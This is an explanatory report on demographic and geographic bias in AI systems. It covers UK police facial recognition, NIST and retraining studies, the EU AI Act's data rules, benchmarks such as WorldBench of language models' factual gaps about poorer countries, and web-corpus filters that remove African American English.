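Police leaders knew of these results more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, describes internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the country's forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced it. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the month after issuing it.

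The documents don't show how much useful information the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only seven percentage points, which would suggest that most of the lost leads were wrong. But blurred or badly lit images tend to get lower scores, so a strict threshold may also discard many correct matches in real cases. To find out, someone would have to count how many of the leads pointed to the right person.

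The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but the published figures suggest it was about 0.8 or lower. The Home Office says that at the operational setting the program finds the right person in over 99% of searches in which that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the program reaches that rate only at thresholds in this range, where false-positive rates differ widely between groups. The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

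Ministers were first warned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory's final report followed in April 2025, according to a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. But the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, heard about the bias only in the week before its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing. Writing for the APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, two commissioners said police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

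### The replacement and the new rules

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, a French company. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a similar method, and a separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that it can search with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. By November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) was calling the new program "without bias", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. A finding of no significant variation means that any remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance in the test. The old program's false positives would also have passed this check at a threshold of 0.85, where the laboratory measured 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. Unlike the old program, the new one can reportedly pass without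 losing a large share of correct matches.

In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to start work in 2026, but now says that forces can adopt it from 2027. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of findings by the police inspectorate, reports 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure was 14% under the stricter threshold of 2024, so police have probably not returned to that threshold.

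The Home Office had defended the old software partly by saying that trained people check every suggestion. In November 2026 the inspectorate found weaknesses in those checks. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody had counted how many people officers had questioned by mistake.

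The government now plans a law on police use of biometrics, with a new oversight body that can monitor compliance. The Home Office outlines the plan in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) and says it will require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks, among other things, how national technical standards will emerge and whether the new body will have enough resources.

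### Evidence from algorithms made in different countries

The test of the police software examined its outputs, and the report has no information about the faces Cognitec used to train it. The results don't fit a simple shortage of Black faces in the training data. Such a shortage should have raised false positives for Black men too, but at a threshold of 0.8 their rate was 0.4%, compared with 9.9% for Black women. Asian volunteers also had many false positives at that threshold, but they were the easiest to find at 0.9.

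*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports a much larger audit, in which NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Face recognition thus had gaps between groups, as Gender Shades had found in gender classification.

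With good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates on East Asian faces, in some cases lower than on white faces. Their developers probably trained them on more East Asian faces. If those faces were simply harder to tell apart, the Chinese algorithms should have had high false-positive rates on them too. Grother and colleagues treat the developer's location as a stand-in for the make-up of the training data.

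The developer's country is only a stand-in for the training data, which NIST did not see. Chinese developers may also have tested and tuned their products more carefully on East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues say they did not analyse cause and effect. Their comparison also explains less about sex than about race. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men with most algorithms and datasets, and the report describes no set of developers for whom this was reversed.

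NIST has since offered an explanation that sounds quite different. Its web page *FRTE Demographics* attributes false positives mainly to "anatomic similarity of the faces" and notes that they occur even in pristine photographs. For example, the 401 volunteers in the UK test included a pair of identical twins, and pictures of the two got scores in the range normal for two pictures of one person. The program never mistook one twin for the other, because each twin's own picture scored higher still. Better cameras would do little to prevent false positives caused by similar faces. They matter more for false negatives, which rise when, for example, a dark-skinned face is underexposed.

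The same page says that under-representation in the training data can raise a group's false positives, and the two explanations are compatible. A recognition network learns features that help it tell apart the people in its training data. If few of them are East Asian, it learns little about the features that distinguish one East Asian person from another, and it will give high scores to pairs of strangers. Those scores are high partly because the faces are alike and partly because the network hasn't learned the features that differ. The results for Chinese algorithms suggest that the effect of the training data can be large.

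Developers can also reduce the disparity by changing how the program searches. NIST found several one-to-many search algorithms with no detectable difference in false-positive rates between groups. Idemia, which supplies the UK's replacement software, made at least one of them. Grother and colleagues point out that such a program can draw on the whole database, while one that compares only two photographs cannot. It could, for instance, discount a high score for a face that resembles many others. Idemia's program could therefore produce a fair result without balanced training data, and an unfair result from Cognitec's program does not show that its data were skewed.

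### Training on different mixtures of faces

If scarcity in the training data causes the gaps, training on equal numbers from each group should close them. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) by retraining models on different mixtures. They used BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four categories that its makers labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They then tested how accurately each model could decide whether two pictures showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs per category from a separate collection, Racial Faces in the Wild. They defined bias as the variance in a model's accuracy across the four categories, which is zero if the model is equally accurate on all of them.

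First they trained models on one category at a time, using four training methods and repeating each run five times, for a total of 80 models. The category of the training faces affected accuracy much more than the method did, which is direct evidence that data shape the disparity. But models trained only on African faces or only on Caucasian faces recognised Asian faces better than models trained only on Asian faces did. Training on African faces alone also produced less bias than training on a balanced set.

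Next they varied the racial mix of the training data, comparing the balanced set with 88 others. Every set had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each, so only the proportions changed. The balanced set had neither the highest average accuracy nor the most equal results across groups. In one comparison, raising the African share from 25% to 30% and lowering the others to 23.3% each made the results more equal, while overall accuracy stayed at 75%. The most accurate mix was 75% African and 25% Caucasian. The most equal was 75% Asian and 25% African, with no Caucasian or Indian faces.

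These results are not surprising if some pictures are more informative than others. The models' representations of African and Caucasian faces were more spread out than those of the other groups. Gwilliam and colleagues suggest that a model learns more from a group whose faces it spreads widely, because the features it needs to separate them also help it tell other people apart. If so, equal shares of training data would give unequal results. The errors on the two groups also differed at a 50/50 split in the example at the start of this report.

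Models trained on Asian faces may have done poorly partly because their training pictures were cropped differently from the test pictures. In the training collection, Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame than African and Caucasian ones, while in the test collection all four groups filled a similar share. If cropping did affect the results, the labels "African" and "Asian" partly stand for differences in photography. Gwilliam and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in size but argue that it doesn't fully explain the results. If it did, they say, an even split between African and Caucasian faces should have been the fairest mixture, and it was not.

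There are further reasons not to assume that their best mixture would work elsewhere. An accuracy of 75% is poor for a yes-or-no question, since guessing would be right about half the time. Nobody knows whether the same proportions would suit a commercial system that is right more than 99% of the time. The best of 89 mixtures also probably did well partly by luck. Low variance can mean that a model is equally bad for everyone. Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, but in a police search it is mostly false positives that put innocent people under suspicion. The experiment does convincingly support the narrower conclusion that equal numbers are not enough to produce equal accuracy.

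In their last experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people per category and 10 pictures of each person, then added 12,500 pictures to one category at a time. The new pictures were either five more of each person already in the category or pictures of 1,250 new people. Adding pictures of the same people improved accuracy more in all but one of the comparisons. When those people were Caucasian, the extra pictures helped with African faces almost as much as with Caucasian ones. Counting only the number of people from each group in a dataset would miss this effect.

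### Hairstyles, photographs and synthetic faces

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, looked at test sets whose makers had called them fair because they held equal numbers of people and images from each group. They argue that head pose, brightness and image quality drive accuracy in matching one face with another, and that these numbers do not. Those factors can still differ between groups in a set with equal numbers, so someone testing a system on it might mistake an effect of lighting for an effect of race.

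Hair has a similar effect. A beard changes how much similarity a program finds between two pictures, whether they show one man or two, and beards are more common in some groups than in others. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the Accuracy Bias by Facial Hairstyle Be Reduced Through Balancing the Training Data?*, trained a model on equal amounts of clean-shaven and bearded pictures of the same people. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of picture did not shrink. Larger training sets raised accuracy for both but left the gap in place, so imbalance in the data evidently did not cause it. A beard covers part of the face, and a model cannot learn from the covered part however many examples it has.

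Real photographs are hard to balance on so many features at once, and people rarely consent to their use. Image generators might solve both problems by producing pictures of invented people. Korshunov and colleagues (2025) used two generators to build a training set with balanced demographic groups, then compared models trained on it with models trained on the same number of real people. The models trained on synthetic faces were less accurate on difficult test images. Some of the balanced synthetic sets showed promise for reducing differences in performance between racial groups, but the results depended on the generator and on how the researchers varied the pictures of each invented person. Image generators also have their own training data and may draw some groups with less variety than others.

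### "Representative" data in the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software for identifying people remotely by their faces. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the place and setting of its use. Developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, take steps against them and identify gaps in the data. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

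The Act does not bind British police, but it covers companies that sell to forces in the EU. Its duties for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

The retraining experiments make it hard to interpret "representative" as a rule about proportions. A training set that mirrored the people police arrest would contain very few Black women, while one with equal shares of each group would not resemble the people on whom police use the system. Neither would guarantee equal error rates. The mixture that gave Gwilliam and colleagues the most equal results left out two of the four groups, so it would fail a test based on proportions. The words "sufficiently" and "appropriate" allow a more useful reading, that the data are good enough if the finished system's errors are acceptable for each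 group at the threshold its users will choose. Article 10's separate duty to look for bias supports this reading. In Britain, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) already asks forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, whether these come from the training data, the design of the technology or the choice of people on a watchlist.

The case for balance is stronger for test data, which Article 10 also covers, than for training data. If the National Physical Laboratory had chosen its 401 volunteers to match the demographics of people arrested, about four would have been Black women. It tested 60 Black women and found a false-positive rate of 9.9%, which it could hardly have detected with four.

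## WorldBench: language models' errors about rich and poor countries

Language models answering from memory tend to make larger factual errors about poor countries than about rich ones. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) measured this by asking 20 models the same questions about almost every country. The average error was about 1.5 times as large for sub-Saharan Africa as for North America.

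WorldBench compares language models' figures with published ones, country by country. Its results are evidence of uneven knowledge and do not measure political leaning, though people sometimes group it with studies of ideological bias. A model does not take a political position by giving the wrong unemployment rate for Chad, for example.

### Eleven statistics for about 200 countries

The World Bank publishes yearly statistics on nearly every country, whatever its size or wealth. Moayeri and colleagues chose 11 that a lay person could understand: population, gross domestic product (GDP), GDP per worker, unemployment, deaths in childbirth, women's share of seats in parliament, education spending, access to electricity, farmland, carbon dioxide emissions per person and the share of energy from renewable sources. On average, 202 countries had a figure for each statistic, so each model was asked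 2,225 questions.

Such even coverage is unusual. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions from OpenAI, could hardly reveal a gap between rich and poor countries. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that only 8.4% of its questions refer to the Global South. More than a third of those concern Colombia, and nearly all the questions on Colombia are about when a municipality was founded.

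The 20 models all came out in 2023. Fifteen were models that anyone could download, with 2.7 to 14 billion weights, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. The five commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, and two versions of Cohere's Command, one of which could search the web. The researchers told each model to reply with only a number, showed it an example for Switzerland, and then asked about another country. A program extracted a number from 88.9% of the replies, and a hand check of 945 of these found that it had extracted the right number in 98.7%. The researchers excluded replies without a usable number, so failing to answer about an unfamiliar country did not count against a model. They used the average of the World Bank's figures for the past three years as the correct value.

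For an answer a and a correct value b, the error is

error = |a − b| / max(a, b).

If a country's unemployment rate is 10% and the model answers 6%, the error is |6 − 10| / 10 = 0.4. An answer of 10% when the true rate is 6% also gives 0.4. An answer ten times too high gives 0.9. Since the error can never exceed 1, a few absurd answers have only a limited effect on the average.

### Larger errors for poorer countries

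The average error across all models and statistics was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank counts only the United States, Canada and Bermuda as North America, but the error was almost the same, 0.321, for Europe and Central Asia, a region of more than 50 countries. The error rose from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income, 13 of them European, while the 15 with the largest were all low-income, with errors up to nearly three times as high.

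Sub-Saharan Africa had the highest error of the seven regions in 15 of the 20 models. High-income countries had the lowest error of the four income groups in 19 models, and low-income countries had the highest in 18. Any grouping of countries will produce some gap by chance, so Moayeri and colleagues sorted the countries into random groups ten times for each model. For nearly every model, the gaps between the actual groups were far larger than the gaps between the random groups.

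Part of the gap may come from how the study measures error. In almost every rich country the whole population has electricity, so a model that always answers "100" makes no mistakes there. For a country where half the people have electricity, the same answer gives an error of 0.5. Carbon dioxide emissions per person are tiny in the poorest countries. An answer that is 0.1 tonnes too high gives an error of 0.5 if the true figure is 0.1 tonnes, but about 0.01 if it is 10 tonnes. Emissions were among the statistics that contributed most to the gaps, along with renewable energy and unemployment. But gaps appeared for almost all of the 11 statistics, and they were larger when the researchers used medians, which are less sensitive to extreme errors than averages are.

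The errors were large for rich countries too. Most models had an average error near 0.4, and the best had 0.19. The lowest errors for a single statistic were 3.6% for population and 5.8% for access to electricity. More recent chatbots also misstate official figures for the largest economies. The IMF's *StatGPT* (2026) reports a test that asked chatbots for the growth rates of the G7 countries (described in Conversable Economist's *StatGPT: The Dangers of Asking AI About Statistics*, 2026). The paper concluded that chatbots "frequently provide dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect figures".

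### Old figures and invented citations

Moayeri and colleagues also compared the answers with the figures for single years, and 13 of the 20 models came closest to those for 2021. In one case the average error was 0.50 against the 2021 figures and 0.54 against those for 2022. National statistics often appear a year or more after the period they describe, so a model trained in 2022 or early 2023 would have seen few figures newer than 2021, which is a mild form of historical skew.

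Some models named a source even though the prompt asked only for a number. They mentioned the World Bank, whose figures the researchers could check, in 650 replies. The average error in these replies was 0.465, no better than in replies without a source. One answer was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten. Another had an error of 0.383 for the year it cited but was within 4% of the following year's figure.

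The researchers took the citations as a sign that many models had probably been trained on World Bank data. This is plausible but not certain, because a model could learn the phrase "according to the World Bank" from news articles without being trained on the tables. Either way, a citation generated from memory is no evidence that the number beside it comes from that source.

### A fact can be in the data and still be hard to recall

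People write far more about Germany than about Niger, and Moayeri and colleagues suspected that the availability of training data plays a large role in the gap. They left the cause open for two reasons. First, the World Bank publishes these figures for poor countries as well as rich ones, so if its tables were in the training data, the answers for Niger were too. Second, on a scale from −1 to 1, the error's correlation was only −0.14 with population and −0.19 with GDP. The correlation with GDP per worker was stronger, at −0.40, which means that errors tended to be smaller where workers produced more.

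The first difficulty is less serious than it looks, because a fact that appears once in a corpus is much harder to learn than one that appears thousands of times. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied this with scholarly references. They asked 38 models for ten publications on each of 24 topics and gave the answers a score from 0 to 1, according to whether the publications existed, had the right details and suited the topic. For 16 openly released models, the scores roughly followed the formula

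score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in the scores.

By this formula, a model with 70 billion weights would score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on a topic with a hundred. A model with 405 billion weights would score about 0.81 and 0.40, which is better on both topics, but the gap between the topics stays almost the same. The biggest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has some 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

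One objection to this comparison is that the question about rural school dropout would be harder even if the model remembered every publication equally well. The model must find ten of the 32 works that exist, while on climate change it can pick any ten from more than a million, including very famous ones. A further result avoids this problem. Among correctly recalled works, the median number of citations was 2,419 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion version. The smaller model thus recalled mainly the most cited works, as one would expect if frequent mentions in the training text made a work easier to remember.

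The study is only correlational, and it concerns publications rather than countries. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they measured frequency by counting works in a scholarly database.

Frequency may also affect whether a model can recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but failed to produce when asked. It compares facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages. In 10 of 13 models, the two groups differed substantially more in recall of stored facts than in storage. A model could therefore have learned Niger's maternal mortality from a World Bank table and still give a wrong figure. This would explain the errors despite the presence of the tables, but nobody has yet shown that it happened with the models in WorldBench.

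### News events and national wealth

A later benchmark, *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025), found a much closer connection with GDP. It tested nine models on events in 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025. A language model wrote the questions from news articles cited in Wikipedia's lists of notable events for each country and year. Accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for 12 countries than for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some of the events happened after the models' training had ended, but nine countries still had gaps of at least 20 points when only events from before 2023 were counted.

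On these earlier events, accuracy correlated at 0.73 with GDP and only 0.15 with population. Part of the disagreement with WorldBench over GDP may be statistical. TiEBe's figure is based on the countries' ranks, so the size of the American economy's lead doesn't affect it. WorldBench used Pearson's correlation, which a few enormous economies can dominate. TiEBe's figure falls to 0.56 with Pearson's correlation and the logarithm of GDP, which reduces the influence of those economies. The questions also differ. TiEBe's are about events, and journalists around the world report on those in large economies. WorldBench's come from a World Bank table, which has one line for every country.

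TiEBe offers little evidence about the poorest countries because Wikipedia's lists of events cover countries unevenly. The lists yielded 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom and 59 about Papua New Guinea. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, only 31 English questions concerned events before 2023. The lists may also favour events that the foreign press covered, in which case models know less about other events than the benchmark indicates.

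TiEBe also repeated the questions in local languages. For 10 of 16 countries, this changed accuracy by less than 3 points on average, so the language of the question was not the main problem there. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic, for questions about Ethiopia, and in Tok Pisin, for questions about Papua New Guinea. People who ask in these languages face gaps both in what the model has learned about their country and in how well it handles their language.

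GDP and population are indirect measures of how much text exists about a place, and internet access may be a closer one. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) had models estimate what people in different countries believe about their fellow citizens' support for climate action. The estimates were more accurate for countries where more people use the internet, but internet use explained only 8% to 24% of the variation, depending on the model. GDP per person explained a similar share, 11% to 27%. Since richer countries also have more people online, the two are hard to separate.

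### A retraining experiment in Portuguese

These tests left the training data unchanged. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) tested the effect of adding training data in another language. They took TinyLlama, a small model trained on a trillion tokens of English text (a token is a word or part of a word), and trained it further on about 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. They compared it with a version of TinyLlama trained on another trillion tokens of English, using 14 Portuguese tasks scored so that random guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

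| Training | Score on Portuguese tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 trillion English tokens | 17.4 |
| 2 trillion English tokens | 20.9 |
| 1 trillion English and about 120 billion Portuguese tokens | 27.1 |
| about 120 billion Portuguese tokens only | 11.7 |

Adding the extra Portuguese text helped the model more than adding eight times as much English text, which is direct evidence that missing data held the model back. The model trained only on Portuguese scored low, so the English text helped too. What a model learns from well-covered material can improve its performance on less-covered material, much as photographs of one group improved face recognition for others.

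The experiment does not settle why models make the errors about poor countries that WorldBench found, because its tasks test language more than knowledge of countries. Some tasks come from two Brazilian university entrance exams, but half are translations of English tests, such as judging whether a film review is positive. To explain the errors, researchers would have to add texts about only some poor countries to a model's training data and see whether the errors fell only for those countries.

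### Gaps in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the gaps have persisted in more demanding tests. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models, some released in 2026, on 9,045 questions that require a list of facts, such as all the nominees for an award in a certain year. The score, from 0 to 100, falls if the list omits correct items or includes wrong ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest among models that answered without a separate reasoning stage, at 36.5. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7. The answers all came from Wikipedia, which developers commonly train models on, so here too the facts were probably in the training data.

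Models from every developer did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute this to training data that under-represent these continents, but they infer this from the scores, and the results for South America fit the explanation badly. Scores for South America were also high, and in most models they were the highest outside the United States. Yet an audit that Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini cite found that less than 0.2% of the data in a large set of text, speech and video collections originated in South America, although text about a continent can come from elsewhere. Some topics were also much easier than others, and the questions differ between continents, whereas WorldBench asked the same 11 about every country. Because 78% of the questions are about North America, the samples for other continents are small, and the overall score is a poor measure of performance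 on them.

Models also lack knowledge about places inside rich countries. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models, some with web search, on 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. The questions came from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums. The best scores were 56.8% on questions with verbal answers and 15.5% on questions with numerical ones. The numerical test was strict, since an answer had to be within 2% of the true value. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a study of facts about Nigeria and other African countries, found the same weakness with numbers. Figures such as an American county's median income or Niger's maternal mortality rate may appear in an official table and almost nowhere else.

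Gao and colleagues instead think the poor numerical results come from a limitation in how the models are built, not a lack of training data, partly because larger models were not consistently better. In the Qwen family, a model with 235 billion weights scored 27.3% on the verbal questions, slightly less than one with 14 billion. This gives reason to doubt that size alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out scarce data as the cause. The training data for all the Qwen models may have contained equally little about these counties, and the study did not train any model on more local text.

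### Looking up the answer

Developers can also let a model look up documents before it answers, which is known as retrieval. Cohere's Command was the only model in WorldBench that had it. Web search reduced Command's average error from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between the income groups with the highest and lowest errors from 0.15 to 0.02, about what random groups would produce. But all 20 models, including Command with web search, still had a gap of at least 0.1 between the best and worst regions.

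The World Bank's figures suit this method because they are on the web for nearly every country, in the same form and under the same name. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder case. The researchers gave three models 600 statements from the news, 100 from each of six regions, and asked whether each was true, false or unclear. Half the statements were true. The models answered from memory, then with a tool for searching Wikipedia, and finally with the article that contained the answer. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy first for North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, which the researchers call the Global North, and then for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

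| | From memory | With Wikipedia search | With the right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

When the models had the right article, the gap between North and South almost disappeared. This is an upper limit, because for a false statement the article was the published fact-check, and the model only had to read it. With Wikipedia search, accuracy fell in every case. The gap grew from 14 to 29 points for Claude and grew slightly for Llama, and it stayed at about 19 points for GPT-4o.

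Most of the decline came from GPT-4o answering "unclear" more often. It gave that answer to 184 statements from memory and to 396 after searching, and the study counted each one as a failure. It called a true statement false or a false one true 26 times from memory and 7 times after searching, so someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong verdicts might prefer the version with search. But a general encyclopedia often has nothing on a local news story, and GPT-4o with search reached a correct verdict on only 19% of statements from Africa.

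Web search had similarly mixed effects on LocalBench. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 35.6% on verbal questions but rose from 6.2% to 15.5% on numerical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5% to 56.8% on verbal questions and stayed at 12.8% on numerical ones. (The paper puts Gemini's gain on verbal questions at 13.6 points, but that is the difference from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.) Many of the benchmark's answers came from county newsletters or Reddit threads, which search engines cover poorly. A search can also return pages about the wrong place or year, which the model then has to filter out.

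In ListQA, supplying the Wikipedia page that held the answer raised the scores of nine models by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7. The researchers chose the page, so this again measures how well models read, not how well they search. They did not report these results by continent, so we don't know whether the gap for Africa and Asia closed.

Querying a statistical agency's database is a more reliable way to get official statistics than searching the web. The IMF has built a system in which a language model translates the user's question into a database query, and the database, not the model, supplies the published figure. For any country in the database, the answer doesn't depend on how often people have written about that country. The method can't help with local events or unpublished statistics, and official figures may be rough estimates where a country has little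 money for surveys.

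## Web-text filters and speakers of African American English

Before training a language model, developers delete most of the web pages they have collected, using automatic rules meant to catch junk, pornography and abuse. These rules can remove far more of one group's writing than another's. In C4, a widely used corpus of English web pages, a banned-word filter removed 42% of the pages that a classifier had labelled African American English and 6.2% of those labelled white-aligned English. Language models also tend to harshly judge people who write in this dialect. The evidence suggests that this prejudice comes more from how other people write about the dialect's speakers than from the filters.

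African American English is a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. Its rules differ from those of standard American English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) gives the examples "he be walking to school", in which the bare "be" marks a habit, and "she fun", in which the speaker omits "is".

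### From web crawl to corpus

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, began as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced how the snapshot was filtered. A program kept the pages it rated at least 99% likely to be English, which left 1.1 billion. Further rules removed lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences or with placeholder text. These and similar rules cut the collection to 395 million pages.

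The block list came next, deleting every page that contained any word from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene" terms, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. The list includes "sex" as well as slurs. This step removed another 30 million pages, which made up 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

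Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with deletion. In a small sample of 50 pages that they read, they found nothing offensive or sexual in 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay". Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex marriage.

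### How unequal deletion shrinks a dialect's share

Dodge and colleagues compared dialects using a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. The program assigned each page to the most likely of four varieties of English. The block list deleted 42% of the pages classified as African American English, 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, 6.2% of those classified as white-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest.

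A filter changes a group's share of the corpus according to the formula

new share = old share × (fraction of the group's pages kept) / (fraction of all pages kept).

If the filter deletes the same fraction of every group's pages, the shares stay as they were. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, a study of African American English in 12 public corpora, give counts with which to work out the real case. Before the block list, 447,032 of C4's 395 million pages were labelled African American English, a share of 0.113%. Afterwards there were 280,604 in 365 million. The list had kept 62.8% of these pages and 92.4% of all pages, so the new share was

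0.113% × 0.628 / 0.924 ≈ 0.077%,

about a third lower. (The removal rate in these counts is 37%, a little below the earlier figure of 42%.)

Several mild filters in a row can reduce a dialect's share of the training data as much as one severe filter. Suppose each of five filters keeps 80% of the dialect's pages and 90% of all other pages. If the dialect started as a small part of the data, its share falls to about (0.8 / 0.9)⁵ = 55% of what it was. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because different filters may delete the same pages.

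The block list explains only part of the scarcity, however. Pages in the dialect made up about one in 900 before it ran, so an even-handed filter would have left them just as rare. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters do, since transcripts of everyday conversation are hard to find online.

The labels are also unreliable. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics, to read pages from C4 that the classifier had assigned to the dialect. The annotators found recognisable features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the pages, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the figure was lowest where the classifier was most confident. Many pages were lists of search terms or of rappers' names. The 42% therefore describes a mixture of African American English and pages with similar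 vocabulary, and the true rate for the dialect could be higher or lower. The direction of the effect is better established, because a separate program that looks for grammatical features found every one of them less often after the block list had run.

### Scores for "quality"

Many developers also score the remaining pages for quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from reference texts: Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Such a classifier works like the Perceptron, but its inputs are words and short phrases instead of light readings. A page scores well if its wording resembles that of the reference texts.

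Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, matched to census data by postal code. Articles from bigger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. A newspaper's average score was one percentage point higher with each doubling of local home values, or with each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Together, the school and area characteristics explained 14% of the variation in scores among 968 schools.

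An article's topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food, and opinion pieces with words like "I" and "you" scored 5 points lower than those without. The comparison between areas did not adjust for topic, so it may partly reflect what students in different places write about. The scores also had little to do with quality in the usual sense. Unreliable news sites scored as high as reliable ones, and Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

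Deas and colleagues measured the effect of dialect, which Gururangan and colleagues had not done, using 16 more recent filters that score a page for its language, toxicity or quality. They gave each filter equal numbers of pages in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans, and 13 of the 16 gave lower average scores to the African American English pages. Two of the three exceptions had been trained with Wikipedia as a model of good writing, so a formal reference text doesn't always put the dialect at a disadvantage. The study compared average scores, and how many pages a developer would lose depends on the cutoff. Page length may also explain part of the difference, because the African American English pages were about a third shorter and GPT-3's filter, at least, gave lower scores to shorter texts.

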